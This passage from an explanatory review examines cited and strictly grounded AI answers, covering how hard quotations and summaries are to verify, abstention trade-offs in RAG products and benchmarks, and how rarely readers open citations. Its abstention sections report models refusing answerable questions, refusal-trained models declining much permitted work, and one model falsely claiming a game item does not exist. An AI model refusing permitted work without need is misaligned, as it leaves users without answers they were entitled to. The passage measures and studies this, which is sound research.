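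Another part of the paper suggests that most of the increase came from replacing extracts with quotations. In a sample of 554 ratings of quoted answers, only 144 (26%) were below the top score of 3. Quoted answers therefore averaged between 2.48 (if all 144 scored 1) and 2.74 (if they all scored 2), so even a perfect system could improve on them by at most 21%. If utility roughly doubled overall, the switch to quotations accounts for about two-thirds of the increase or more. This is only an estimate, because annotators' standards shifted between rounds and the sample may not come from the final one.

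The scale also favours short answers. The top score was for a response that "is concise and seems to be a satisfying answer", while a response with too many irrelevant details scored 1. The extracts averaged 236 words, so a list of passages containing the right answer could still get the lowest score. This may fairly reflect what people want, but it means the extracts lost points for length as well as for failing to help.

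Perceived utility also doesn't measure accuracy. Annotators gave this rating before they saw any sources, and the researchers acknowledge that annotators might not know enough to spot errors, so a confident wrong answer could score 3. Gemini's answers scored about as well as the entailed summaries, although Gemini's citations fully supported far fewer sentences.

### Why a summary recovers much of the usefulness

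An entailed summary can leave out what the reader doesn't need and state a conclusion that the sources only imply. A paraphrase can't do either, which is why it was slightly longer than the quotation it replaced. Among quoted answers that missed the top utility score, 65.4% had a paraphrase that reached it, and 89.6% had a summary that did. Because the researchers had picked out the low scores, some of these answers would have scored higher if they had simply been rated again. But that should affect paraphrases and summaries about equally, so the 24-point gap between them is probably real.

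The reasons for low scores differed by type of question. An answer could have more than one problem.

| Type of question | Quoted answers below the top score | Main problems among those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 31% | Too long (37.5%), answer not retrieved (27.5%), answer retrieved but not quoted (25%) |
| Explanations for a third-grader | 28% | Unsuitable style (71.8%), too long (43.6%) |
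| Combining facts | 26% | Too long (62.5%), no conclusion (52.5%) |
| Medical advice | 19% | Too long (80%) |

Quotation is enough when a source already states the answer in words that suit the reader. This was true of most Google searches. Many of the failures there came from retrieving or quoting the wrong passage, which a summary of the same quotations can't fix but a free synthesis sometimes can. For example, the quoted answer to the question of who plays Jack's mother in the comedy *30 Rock* described the role but never named the actress, while the free synthesis correctly added Elaine Stritch. But free synthesis also lets a model add a wrong name from its parametric memory.

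Summaries help with questions that combine facts, because someone has to draw the conclusion, and with explanations for children, because few sources use a child's vocabulary. The quoted answer about how the Episcopal Church is organised included the words "bicameral" and "synodical", while the summary compared the church to a big team. But the simpler wording also introduced the claim that members work together to make sure everyone agrees, when the source mentioned only shared authority.

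The medical answers show what a brief summary may lose. When asked how often people with diabetes should check their blood sugar, GPT-4 combined nine quotations, including instructions for putting a drop of blood on a test strip. The summary needed only four sentences, but it replaced a sensor's readings "every 5 minutes" with "real-time" tracking, dropping one of the few specific frequencies in the answer. The paper's definition allows this, because a summary may omit anything.

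### When people prefer a search engine

Worledge and colleagues also surveyed 200 people, spread evenly over four generations, and analysed the replies of those who had used both search engines and chatbots. They asked which tool people would use for a personal medical issue, a friendly trivia game, filing taxes, and explaining a science topic to a young niece. People preferred search engines when the stakes were high, and chatbots for lower-stakes tasks that needed a lot of research. They valued search engines for being reliable, offering a variety of sources and showing where an answer came from, and chatbots for convenience and personalised answers.

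Respondents could also choose a tool that combines search with a chatbot, but the researchers left it out of the results because few had used one. The survey therefore compares search engines with chatbots that give no citations. It can't show whether people would trust a well-cited summary with a medical question. Habits have also probably changed since 2024 as chatbots have added search.

Based on the survey and the experiment, the researchers recommend extracts or quotations for work such as legal research, where the sources already contain suitable wording and mistakes have serious consequences. They recommend free synthesis for brainstorming, and paraphrases or summaries entailed by the sources for tasks such as simplifying medical records.

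Even an exact quotation can mislead if it gives an abolished rule, such as the one described in *People v. Lopez*, so the advice on legal work needs a qualification. The case for paraphrase also looks weak, because paraphrased answers were as long as quoted ones, took over 40% longer to check and drew no conclusions. Paraphrase is mainly useful for changing the style when nothing may be left out.

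### Newer models quote accurately but too little

The Stanford experiment used answers from 2024 models, and no later study seems to have timed readers on all five kinds of answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of newer models in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines and 222 questions, and told the models to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked the wording of each quotation. A language model then judged whether the quotation alone supported the whole claim, and its verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators. The table shows six of the models.

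| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | Claims with full support in the quotation or elsewhere in the text provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

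Larger models can now copy accurately without masks or special training, at least for short passages. Their weakness is that they summarize several parts of a guideline and then quote only one. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start. Longer sentences had this problem more often, but length did not fully explain why the Claude models did worse than GPT-5.4.

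The second column isn't directly comparable with the 85% coverage of the 2024 summaries, because the Stanford annotators could read the passage around each quotation, whereas the judge in this test saw only the quotation. The last column is a closer match, and in it most of the larger models do as well as the 2024 summaries or slightly better. The questions were also favourable, since a model had written them from the guidelines and the guidelines always contained the answer.

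Most of the larger models' claims follow from the documents, but readers often have to open the guideline and search it to confirm the details, which quotations should spare them. Asking for a quotation to support every point helped most models but didn't eliminate the problem.

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that answers can be easy to verify without any loss of quality. Its system, which ties statements about rare diseases to recorded evidence, scored 4.73 for clinical completeness, compared with 4.08 for a plain model and 3.82 for RAG over guidelines. However, these scores came from language models that barely distinguished the three systems on verifiability until the researchers gave them data on whether the citations were real, so their quality scores are weak evidence of what readers would gain.

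### Quick checks can miss errors

A later experiment shows that faster checking isn't always better. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge short AI-written answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another its three most relevant paragraphs, and the third a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

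The experiment compared aids for checking, not styles of answer, but the choice between source text and rewritten text is similar. The published averages also allow an estimate of how many wrong answers each group caught. If c is that share, then

accuracy − share accepted = 0.3 × c − 0.3 × (1 − c) = 0.3 × (2c − 1)

because accuracy counts the wrong answers that readers caught, the share accepted counts those they missed, and the correct answers they accepted cancel out.

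| Aid | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the kinds of mistakes they made differed greatly. Readers given the explanation accepted nearly everything and caught only about two in five errors. Readers given paragraphs caught the most errors but also rejected roughly 16% of correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough information to confirm them.

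Accuracy also varied with the type of answer. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, all three groups were similarly accurate. For lists and summaries, readers with the full article were more accurate than those with the explanation. This fits the Stanford finding that synthesis is harder to verify, although Irons and colleagues treat their result as exploratory.

The explanations may have been unusually misleading, because the researchers prompted the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. An explanation that gave arguments on both sides might do less harm.

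These participants were all assigned to check answers, but ordinary readers may not check at all. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to study answers from nine AI assistants and judge their accuracy. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references for every assistant, yet their average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. ChatGPT had the highest rates, with students hovering over about 22% of its references and clicking on about 12%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that when summaries take longer to check, readers often don't check them.

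### Showing readers what kind of support they have

One response is to tell readers how each statement relates to its source. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, object that the label "supported" covers both quotations and debatable inferences. They gave four commercial systems a quarterly report on a fictional company and asked for its revenue. One system repeated $847.2 million, while another rounded it to "over $847 million". Asking whether the company is doing well requires more interpretation, because the answer depends on what counts as doing well, which the report may not define.

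One proposed interface marks each statement as, for example, a quotation, a paraphrase or a deduction that relies on an assumption, so that readers know which statements to check most carefully. Its designers haven't tested it with readers. People may also disagree about which label applies, and a model that mislabels an inference as a paraphrase would draw readers' attention away from the statement that most needs checking.

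Worledge and colleagues suggest quoting sources for the most important claims and summarising the rest. Software can check the quotations exactly, without any judgement about labels, but the model still has to select the important claims. In the answer about diabetes, the model could have quoted how often each test takes place and summarised how to do it.

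## Declining to answer when the documents are silent

A strictly grounded system can fail by answering without evidence or by refusing when the evidence is there. Telling a model to use only the supplied documents makes unsupported answers much rarer but usually adds some needless refusals. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how often the documents lack the answer.

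### Two opposite errors

In the library example, answering "1911" without the town history is a missed refusal, and declining with the town history at hand is over-abstention. Each error has its own rate:

missed refusals = unanswerable questions answered / all unanswerable questions

over-abstention = answerable questions refused / all answerable questions

Neither rate means much alone. A system that refuses everything never misses a refusal, and one that answers everything never over-abstains.

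Researchers also disagree about which questions count as answerable. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 7B ten irrelevant documents with each question. The model refused 35.5% of the questions it could normally answer from memory, though it had refused none of them without documents. Zhou and colleagues call this over-refusal, but under strict grounding the refusals were correct because the documents did not contain the answers.

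### What an instruction to decline changes

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) measured both errors on 1,000 questions with three small open models. The basic prompt told the models to answer only from the supplied passages. A second version also told them to decline if the passages didn't contain enough information.

With the added rule, no model answered more than 1% of the questions whose passages lacked the answer. Without it, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of them on one of the two question sets, while the other two models stayed below 4%.

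The rule also had a cost. When the passages did contain the answer, the share of questions answered fell from 91.7% to 79.3%. In 378 cases a model switched from answering to refusing, and 45.8% of the lost answers had been right. The rule therefore removed about 205 wrong answers and 173 right ones. That is worthwhile for anyone who minds a wrong answer as much as they value a right one. (Setiawan required an exact match, so some of the 205 may have been right answers in different words.)

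### Three commercial products

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) compared RAG products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai in August 2026. All three work for CustomGPT.ai, which they disclose. They have published their logs, and their product did not come first. They found afterwards that an instruction to decline had reached the other two products but not theirs, so CustomGPT.ai's refusal rate reflects its default behaviour.

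Researchers collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions, loaded the same collection into every product and asked each question three times. When the products answered, they were right 97.0% to 98.0% of the time. Their refusal rates differed far more, from 0.2% to 11.1%.

Comparing them requires a decision about how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A system that has a probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if

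p > k / (k + 1)

That means 50% confidence for k = 1, 80% for k = 4 and 90% for k = 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating such a threshold in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing. Do Rosario and colleagues applied the penalty after the products had answered, and did not mention it in the prompts.

The scores below are the percentage right minus k times the percentage wrong.

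| Product | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 4 | Score, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 93 | 87 | 78 |
| Google Gemini | 96.8% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 94 | 85 | 70 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 2.2% | 11.1% | 84 | 78 | 67 |

Gemini refuses least and scores highest when the penalty for a wrong answer, k, is small. OpenAI overtakes it where 96.8 − 3.0k = 94.8 − 1.9k, at a k of about 1.8 (or 1.9, depending on how the published figures were rounded). CustomGPT.ai refuses most, but OpenAI outscores it at every k because it gives more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. The difference in wrong answers is small enough to be chance, but CustomGPT.ai's extra refusals clearly didn't give it a lower error rate than OpenAI's.

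In the logs, CustomGPT.ai refused 289 times on questions that the collection covered. Its search had returned no sources in 258 of those cases, so most of these needless refusals were failures of search, and the model was right to decline given what it had. But 98% of its wrong answers on covered questions came with sources attached, and refusing when a search returns nothing can't prevent those mistakes.

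For 18 of the 1,000 questions, the collected document did not contain the answer. The published counts make it possible to separate these questions from the rest, though OpenAI's figures are estimates from rounded shares.

| Product | Covered: right | Covered: wrong | Covered: refused | Not covered, 54 attempts: right, wrong, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96.3% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 6, 6, 42 |
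| Google Gemini | 97.5% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 33, 20, 1 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 88.0% | 2.2% | 9.8% | 6, 3, 45 |

Gemini almost never declined to answer, and most of its answers to questions the documents didn't cover were right anyway. The scoring used by do Rosario and colleagues counts those right answers as errors because the documents didn't support them. This is consistent with strict grounding, but it changes the ranking. CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini somewhere between k = 4 and k = 9 in their scoring, but only at about k = 13 under the plain scoring above.

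The test also had very few questions that the documents didn't cover, which favours a product that always answers. With k = 4 and the rates in the second table, CustomGPT.ai would overtake Gemini once about 10% of questions fell outside the documents. That threshold would probably be lower for a company's private files, since a model can't have learned those answers in training. The difference between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai on uncovered questions, 12 answers out of 54 against 9, is too small to separate them.

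### Needless refusals in benchmarks

In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese about fictional companies and people, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They made 60 unanswerable questions from these, mostly by removing the relevant documents, and translated the whole set into English. The table shows results for four of the 15 models, averaged across the two languages.

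| Model | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best on unanswerable questions. Across Japanese and English, it handled five more of them correctly than GPT-5, but it also refused 21 more answerable questions. Llama did poorly on the unanswerable questions and also refused too many answerable ones, so frequent refusals don't show that a model can tell when evidence is missing. The sample is small, and wording seems to matter a lot. Claude refused 14.8% of the answerable questions in Japanese and 37.0% of the same questions in English.

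In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that leading models could answer and damaged each question or its documents. For example, a company's revenue might appear as both $10 million and $12 million, or a question might ask for a city's average income when the text gives only two people's salaries. Some of the damage was slight enough that a competent model should still answer.

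The best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with a single document (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek-R1). These figures understate how well models refuse, because a model also had to give the right reason. A model failed if it declined because information was missing when the real problem was a contradiction, even though that refusal is much better for a reader than a wrong answer.

Models that missed fewer necessary refusals usually refused more questions they should have answered, and the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78 across models. With single documents, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those answerable questions all had slight flaws, however, so GPT-4o would probably refuse fewer questions with clean documents.

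### Answers from inadequate documents

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of documents as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question can be constructed from it. A document that says only that Ali lives in Paris isn't sufficient to name his country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a weekend train to Marseille.

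When the documents were insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. But leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, or they combined one step from the documents with another from memory. Sometimes they guessed correctly on a yes/no question. A strictly grounded system that declined whenever the documents were insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

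Joren and colleagues therefore propose a softer rule. One model judges whether the documents are sufficient, the answering model estimates its own chance of being right, and a simple statistical model combines the two to predict errors. The developer then chooses how much predicted risk to accept, which amounts to choosing k. In some tests, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. The rule falls short of strict grounding because it can let through a confident answer that the documents don't support.

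### Documents that mislead

Documents can also seem to answer the question but be wrong. Setiawan replaced the right answer in some passages with a wrong one, in one case changing the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You" from Tami Lynn to the actress Anne Archer. The other four passages didn't contain the answer.

Even with the rule to decline, the three models answered 41.6% of these questions on average, and 63% of their answers repeated the planted error. Setiawan counts every answer as a failure. But a model that repeats "Anne Archer" from its only relevant passage has followed the rule of strict grounding, which ties answers to the documents and so doesn't protect against errors in them.

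A system needs something else to compare the passage with to catch the error. Setiawan had each model answer again without documents and refuse if it confidently gave a different answer. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but the models then answered only 33.4% of the questions with good passages and lost about half of the answers they would otherwise have got right. A less strict check, which used a separate model to look for passages contradicting the answer from memory, lost 31.0% of those correct answers. Both checks rely on the parametric memory that grounding is meant to replace, which is unreliable in models this small. Larger models might do better, but Setiawan didn't test any. A second independent source seems a more promising check.

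### Questions that the documents only partly cover

Real questions often have several parts. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote 30 cases in which a user asks three things at once and the supplied material usually covers one or two. Someone moving to Britain might ask whether they must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free and whether their family is covered. If the material doesn't say whether healthcare is free, the model should decline that part and answer the other two.

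Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say which parts it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Claude still answered every covered part, while Llama left 7% unanswered.

The remaining errors were mostly overstatements. When the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, a model answered "no" without qualification to a question about using a bot. When it said that most programmes require a language score of 6.5, a model gave 6.5 as the score needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, which also judged the answers, found such overstatements in 2% of Claude's covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, found them in 17% and 19%. One person wrote all 30 cases, so the exact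 rates mean little, but the instruction clearly prevented most gap-filling and did not prevent overstatement.

### Whether training or better search helps

Training can make models refuse more often, but not necessarily on the right questions. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested models on 300 questions about features of the video game Minecraft that were added to its online encyclopedia after the researchers had copied it. Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to abstain, correctly declined 89.3% of these questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the 700 questions that were answered in the copy.

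In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search before answering, a gentler method lost fewer right answers. After training on examples of which 10% were refusals, a model declined 10.9% of questions, while its share of right answers fell only from 53.0% to 52.5%. Nearly all the refusals therefore replaced wrong answers, though the study treats the result as a failure because adding more refusal examples barely raised the refusal rate. Raising the reward for refusing during reinforcement learning reduced right answers much more.

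Search can also help a model decline to answer, if the model can detect when a search has failed. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared an exact search, which matches phrases and supports the operators AND, OR and NOT, with a hybrid search that also returns passages with a similar meaning. After they removed the passages containing the answers, the model refused 82.8% of questions with the exact search and 76.7% with the hybrid. The rate of unsupported wrong answers was 8.3% with the exact search and 12.8% with the hybrid.

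Zeng and colleagues explain that when an exact search repeatedly finds nothing, this is a clear sign that the evidence is missing, whereas a hybrid search always returns something related. This is plausible, but they don't report whether the exact search also caused more needless refusals. Its accuracy in finding answers was about the same as the hybrid search's in a large collection and slightly lower, on average, in smaller ones.

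Extra searches can make models less likely to decline questions they should decline. In DeclineCraft, a single search raised correct refusals from 17.1% to 56.4% on average, but letting models search up to twice more lowered them to 46.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. One model correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Thakur and colleagues can't tell whether the extra passages or the repeated prompting caused the overall drop in correct refusals.

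Joren and colleagues found that adding documents cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals from 100% to 18.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%. This seems to be the reverse of the single-search result, but they counted refusals on all questions, including those that the documents had made answerable, whereas Thakur and colleagues counted only questions that a model should refuse.

They also found that a model can refuse by falsely denying that the thing in the question exists. Asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the game has no such item, so the answer was zero. The armor exists and gives four points. A model that lacks the relevant documents is justified only in saying that it couldn't find the item.

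### When an answer from memory is better than a refusal

Strict grounding withholds some right answers the model could give from memory. Gemini gave 53 answers to questions the documents didn't cover, 33 right and 20 wrong. Giving those answers was better than not answering if a wrong answer does less than 1.65 times as much harm as a right one does good. Answers from memory were much less accurate across the full set of 1,000 questions, where GPT-5.4 without documents got 28.6% right and about 55% wrong. At that rate, answering is better only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

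Labelling an answer as unsupported by the documents can reduce the harm if it is wrong, because the reader knows to check it or treat it as a guess. Labelled answers are most useful when checking is quick and a mistake does little harm, and they work best for public facts that don't change. For a quiz question about a library's history, "probably 1911, but I found no source" is better than a refusal because it gives the reader a year to search for. Refusing is safer for a drug dose, the current rules on a visa or a clause in a private contract, because the model's information may be out of date or it may never have had any.

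This works only if the label is reliable and readers notice it. None of these experiments tested whether readers do. Abbas and colleagues found that models usually attached citations even to answers from memory, so a developer shouldn't depend on the model to report where an answer came from. Instead, software could first ask for an answer from the documents alone. If the model declined, the software could ask again without documents and show the second answer separately, with no citations.

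A refusal can also be useful if it explains what is missing. When asked about the copper armor, Google's Gemma 4 31B replied that the text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. In the library example, a system could reply that the council report covers the 1962 repairs but not the opening, so the reader would know to look for a town history.

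## Cited answers compared with a plain search engine

Every fact in a strictly grounded system's answer comes from documents that a plain search engine could have returned as links, so the model is useful only if it does something with those documents that the reader would find slow or difficult. If the system declines to answer, the reader can still run an ordinary search.

One view is that a grounded language model is a search engine with an extra source of error. It can't add facts to the documents, so at best it repeats them correctly, and it often doesn't. Xu and colleagues found no support in the cited pages for 11.0% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews. Someone who reads the pages directly avoids that risk.

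The opposite view is that finding documents is the easy part. Suppose someone wants to know how many years after it opened the Harrow Sound library needed repairs. A search returns the town history, which gives the opening year as 1911, and the council report, which gives the repair year as 1962. Neither contains the answer, 51, so the reader has to find both dates and subtract. A harder question might require opening a dozen pages, discarding most of them, reconciling the rest and working out what the technical terms mean.

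The model helps most when the reader would otherwise have given up or trusted the first search result, and its errors do the most damage when the reader would otherwise have read the sources carefully.

### Choosing between two cars

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, randomly assigned people to use a search engine or a language model for five tasks. In each task, participants had to pick the better of two cars for a delivery business, meaning the one with more cargo space for its length. The search engine returned links from Microsoft's Bing, while the model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, answered in sentences.

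The first four tasks used randomly chosen pairs of cars. The last task was the same for everyone, and for it the researchers chose the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, a car the model often got wrong. The model tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
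| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct choices, last task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The model halved the time without a significant change in accuracy on the first four tasks. On the last task, 27 of the model's 51 users received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them asked again about a particular car or measurement, although the cargo space was suspiciously small for a large vehicle. The two groups rated their tools equally reliable.

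The experiment was small, with 90 recruits. The published statistics imply that the analysis of the last task included only 29 search-engine users, 27 of whom chose correctly. A split of 51 to 29 between the two tools is unusual if people had an equal chance of getting either. More people may have dropped out of the search-engine group because it was slower, leaving the more patient searchers. That could explain some of the 46-percentage-point gap in accuracy, but probably not all of it.

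A bigger limitation is that GPT-3.5 answered from what it had learned in training and gave no links, so the experiment compares written answers with search results and doesn't test grounding. But a grounded model could make the same mistake if a page listed figures for both seat positions and the model copied the wrong one. A citation would let readers catch the error if they opened the page and noticed that the figure was for the other position.

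### What warnings change

In a second experiment, 120 people used a model to compare cars. For some of them, software marked a measurement in red if the model had given its number a probability of 50% or less. One group saw only these red marks, and another also saw green marks on the more probable numbers.

On a task where the model's first answer was likely to be wrong, 26% of people without colours chose the right car, compared with 53% with red marks alone and 58% with both colours. The warnings worked mainly by getting people to ask again. In an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) looked at people whose first query asked for the whole comparison. Without warnings, 19 people did this on both the second and third tasks. All 19 got a right answer on the second task and a wrong one on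 the third, and on each task only two asked a meaningful follow-up question. In the groups with warnings, follow-ups rose from 5 of 24 people when the answer was reliable to 15 of 31 when it wasn't.

Warnings would probably help less in a real product. The researchers had arranged for the model to have little confidence in its wrong answer, whereas a real model can be confidently wrong. They also gave the model the correct measurements after the first query, so asking again usually fixed the problem. Even under these conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw warnings chose the wrong car.

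### How often readers open the cited sources

Citations offer a better check than asking the same model twice, but only if readers use them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

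Users also clicked on ordinary results less often when a page had a summary, in 8% of visits compared with 15% for pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one, which could mean that they had found the answer or that they had given up.

The 1% figure is approximate because Pew Research Center counted only the first three links cited in each summary. It also collected the result pages in April, so some summaries may have differed from what people saw in March. Summaries appear more often for longer searches and questions, and people might click less on results for those searches even without a summary. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) adjusted the same data for the form of the search and each person's habits. The differences in clicks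 on results and in ended sessions remained, but the adjustment can't account for everything that differs between searches.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoid that problem with a randomised experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 desktop Google users, who installed a browser extension. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another group saw Google's normal pages. More than 95% of people in each group noticed no change or weren't sure.

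On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 external links per search and those who couldn't clicked on 0.61, so the overview reduced clicks by about 38%. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike. Over two weeks, the typical person made about 16 clicks with overviews and 24 without, a modest difference in absolute terms.

In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to searches with an overview, people opened a cited source about three times per 100 such searches. This is more often than in the Pew data, but nearly all overviews still went unchecked.

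Because both groups used the same search engine, this experiment comes closest to measuring what a written answer adds to the results beneath it. Satisfaction, perceived quality and ease of finding information all averaged about 4 out of 5 with or without overviews. So for everyday searches, people didn't notice much benefit from having the evidence combined for them. They may still have saved a little time, and the experiment didn't test whether they ended up with the right answers. People may also have already found enough on the results page, since more than half of the searches without a visible overview ended without an external click.

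The researchers sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Those who stayed to the end rated satisfaction, quality and ease at only 2.9 to 3.2. Many others uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so these ratings are probably too high. But AI Mode had replaced these people's usual search page without their asking, which is different from choosing a chatbot for a suitable question.

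### The case for synthesis

The benefit should be larger when a question requires reading many documents. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, built a system that answers scientific questions from 45 million open-access papers. *Nature* accepted a version of the paper, as the research institute Ai2 announced in Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). The 2024 preprint describes these steps:

1. Software divides the papers into passages of 250 words and finds the 100 passages closest in meaning to the question. It adds papers from a keyword search of an academic index and from a web search.
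2. A second model reads the question together with each passage and scores how relevant the passage is. Software also takes account of how often other papers cite the source, and keeps no more than three passages from any paper.
3. A language model writes a draft from the best ten passages, with source pointers.
4. The same model writes up to three comments on the draft. If a comment identifies missing material, the system searches again, and the model then revises the draft.
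5. The model looks for claims that need a citation and adds one where it is missing.

OpenScholar's last step attaches sources to claims the model has already written, so the model may not have used some of those sources when writing the claims. The design also allows claims from parametric memory, so OpenScholar is not strictly grounded.

It does solve the problem of invented sources, at least in the sample the researchers checked. The version with an eight-billion-parameter model cited an average of 9.65 papers per answer in computer science and 6.25 in biomedicine, and all of them existed. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without retrieval, invented 78.7% and 94.8% of its references in the two fields.

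Support was much weaker. On questions that needed several papers, OpenScholar's citation F1 scores, which combine precision and coverage, ranged from 37.5 to 63.1 out of 100, depending on the subject and the underlying model. The test is strict, because a sentence fails if its support is cited only in a neighboring sentence. Asai and colleagues describe OpenScholar's citation accuracy as on par with human experts', which would mean that experts' citations often fail this test too.

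To compare the answers themselves, the researchers asked doctoral students and postdoctoral scientists to write and answer 108 questions. These scientists could use Google and academic search engines but no language models, and they spent an average of 56 minutes on each question and answer. Sixteen experts then compared their answers with those from three systems.

| System | System preferred | Tie | Human answer preferred |
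|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar, eight-billion-parameter model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

This is strong evidence that synthesis can be worth having. The human writers had plain retrieval tools and the training to use them, yet other experts usually preferred the answer from OpenScholar with GPT-4o. Its answers were 2.4 times as long as the human ones, but length doesn't seem to explain the result. When 50 of them were cut to about the length of a human answer, experts preferred the shortened version or called it a tie 75% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the full-length answers.

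A preference is weaker evidence of accuracy. The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, long enough to see which answer covered more but hardly long enough to open the cited papers. In a sample of 59 explanations for their choices, 29% mentioned coverage and 9% mentioned citations. Some experts also complained that OpenScholar cited outdated or less representative papers.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from writing an answer. When the researchers removed the second step, which picks the most relevant passages, the GPT-4o version's citation score on the computer science questions fell from 39.5 to 22.9, and its score for correct content fell from 57.7 to 52.4. Removing the comments or the final citation check lowered the scores less. A search engine could use the same step to show the ten best passages without writing an answer. The researchers didn't give the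 experts that option, so the study can't show how much time the passages alone would have saved them.

### Accurate extracts that mislead patients

Selecting and combining evidence can also make an answer worse, even when every sentence has a source. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) sent 178 health searches to Google's AI Overviews and the search assistant Perplexity. They reported the work in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML.

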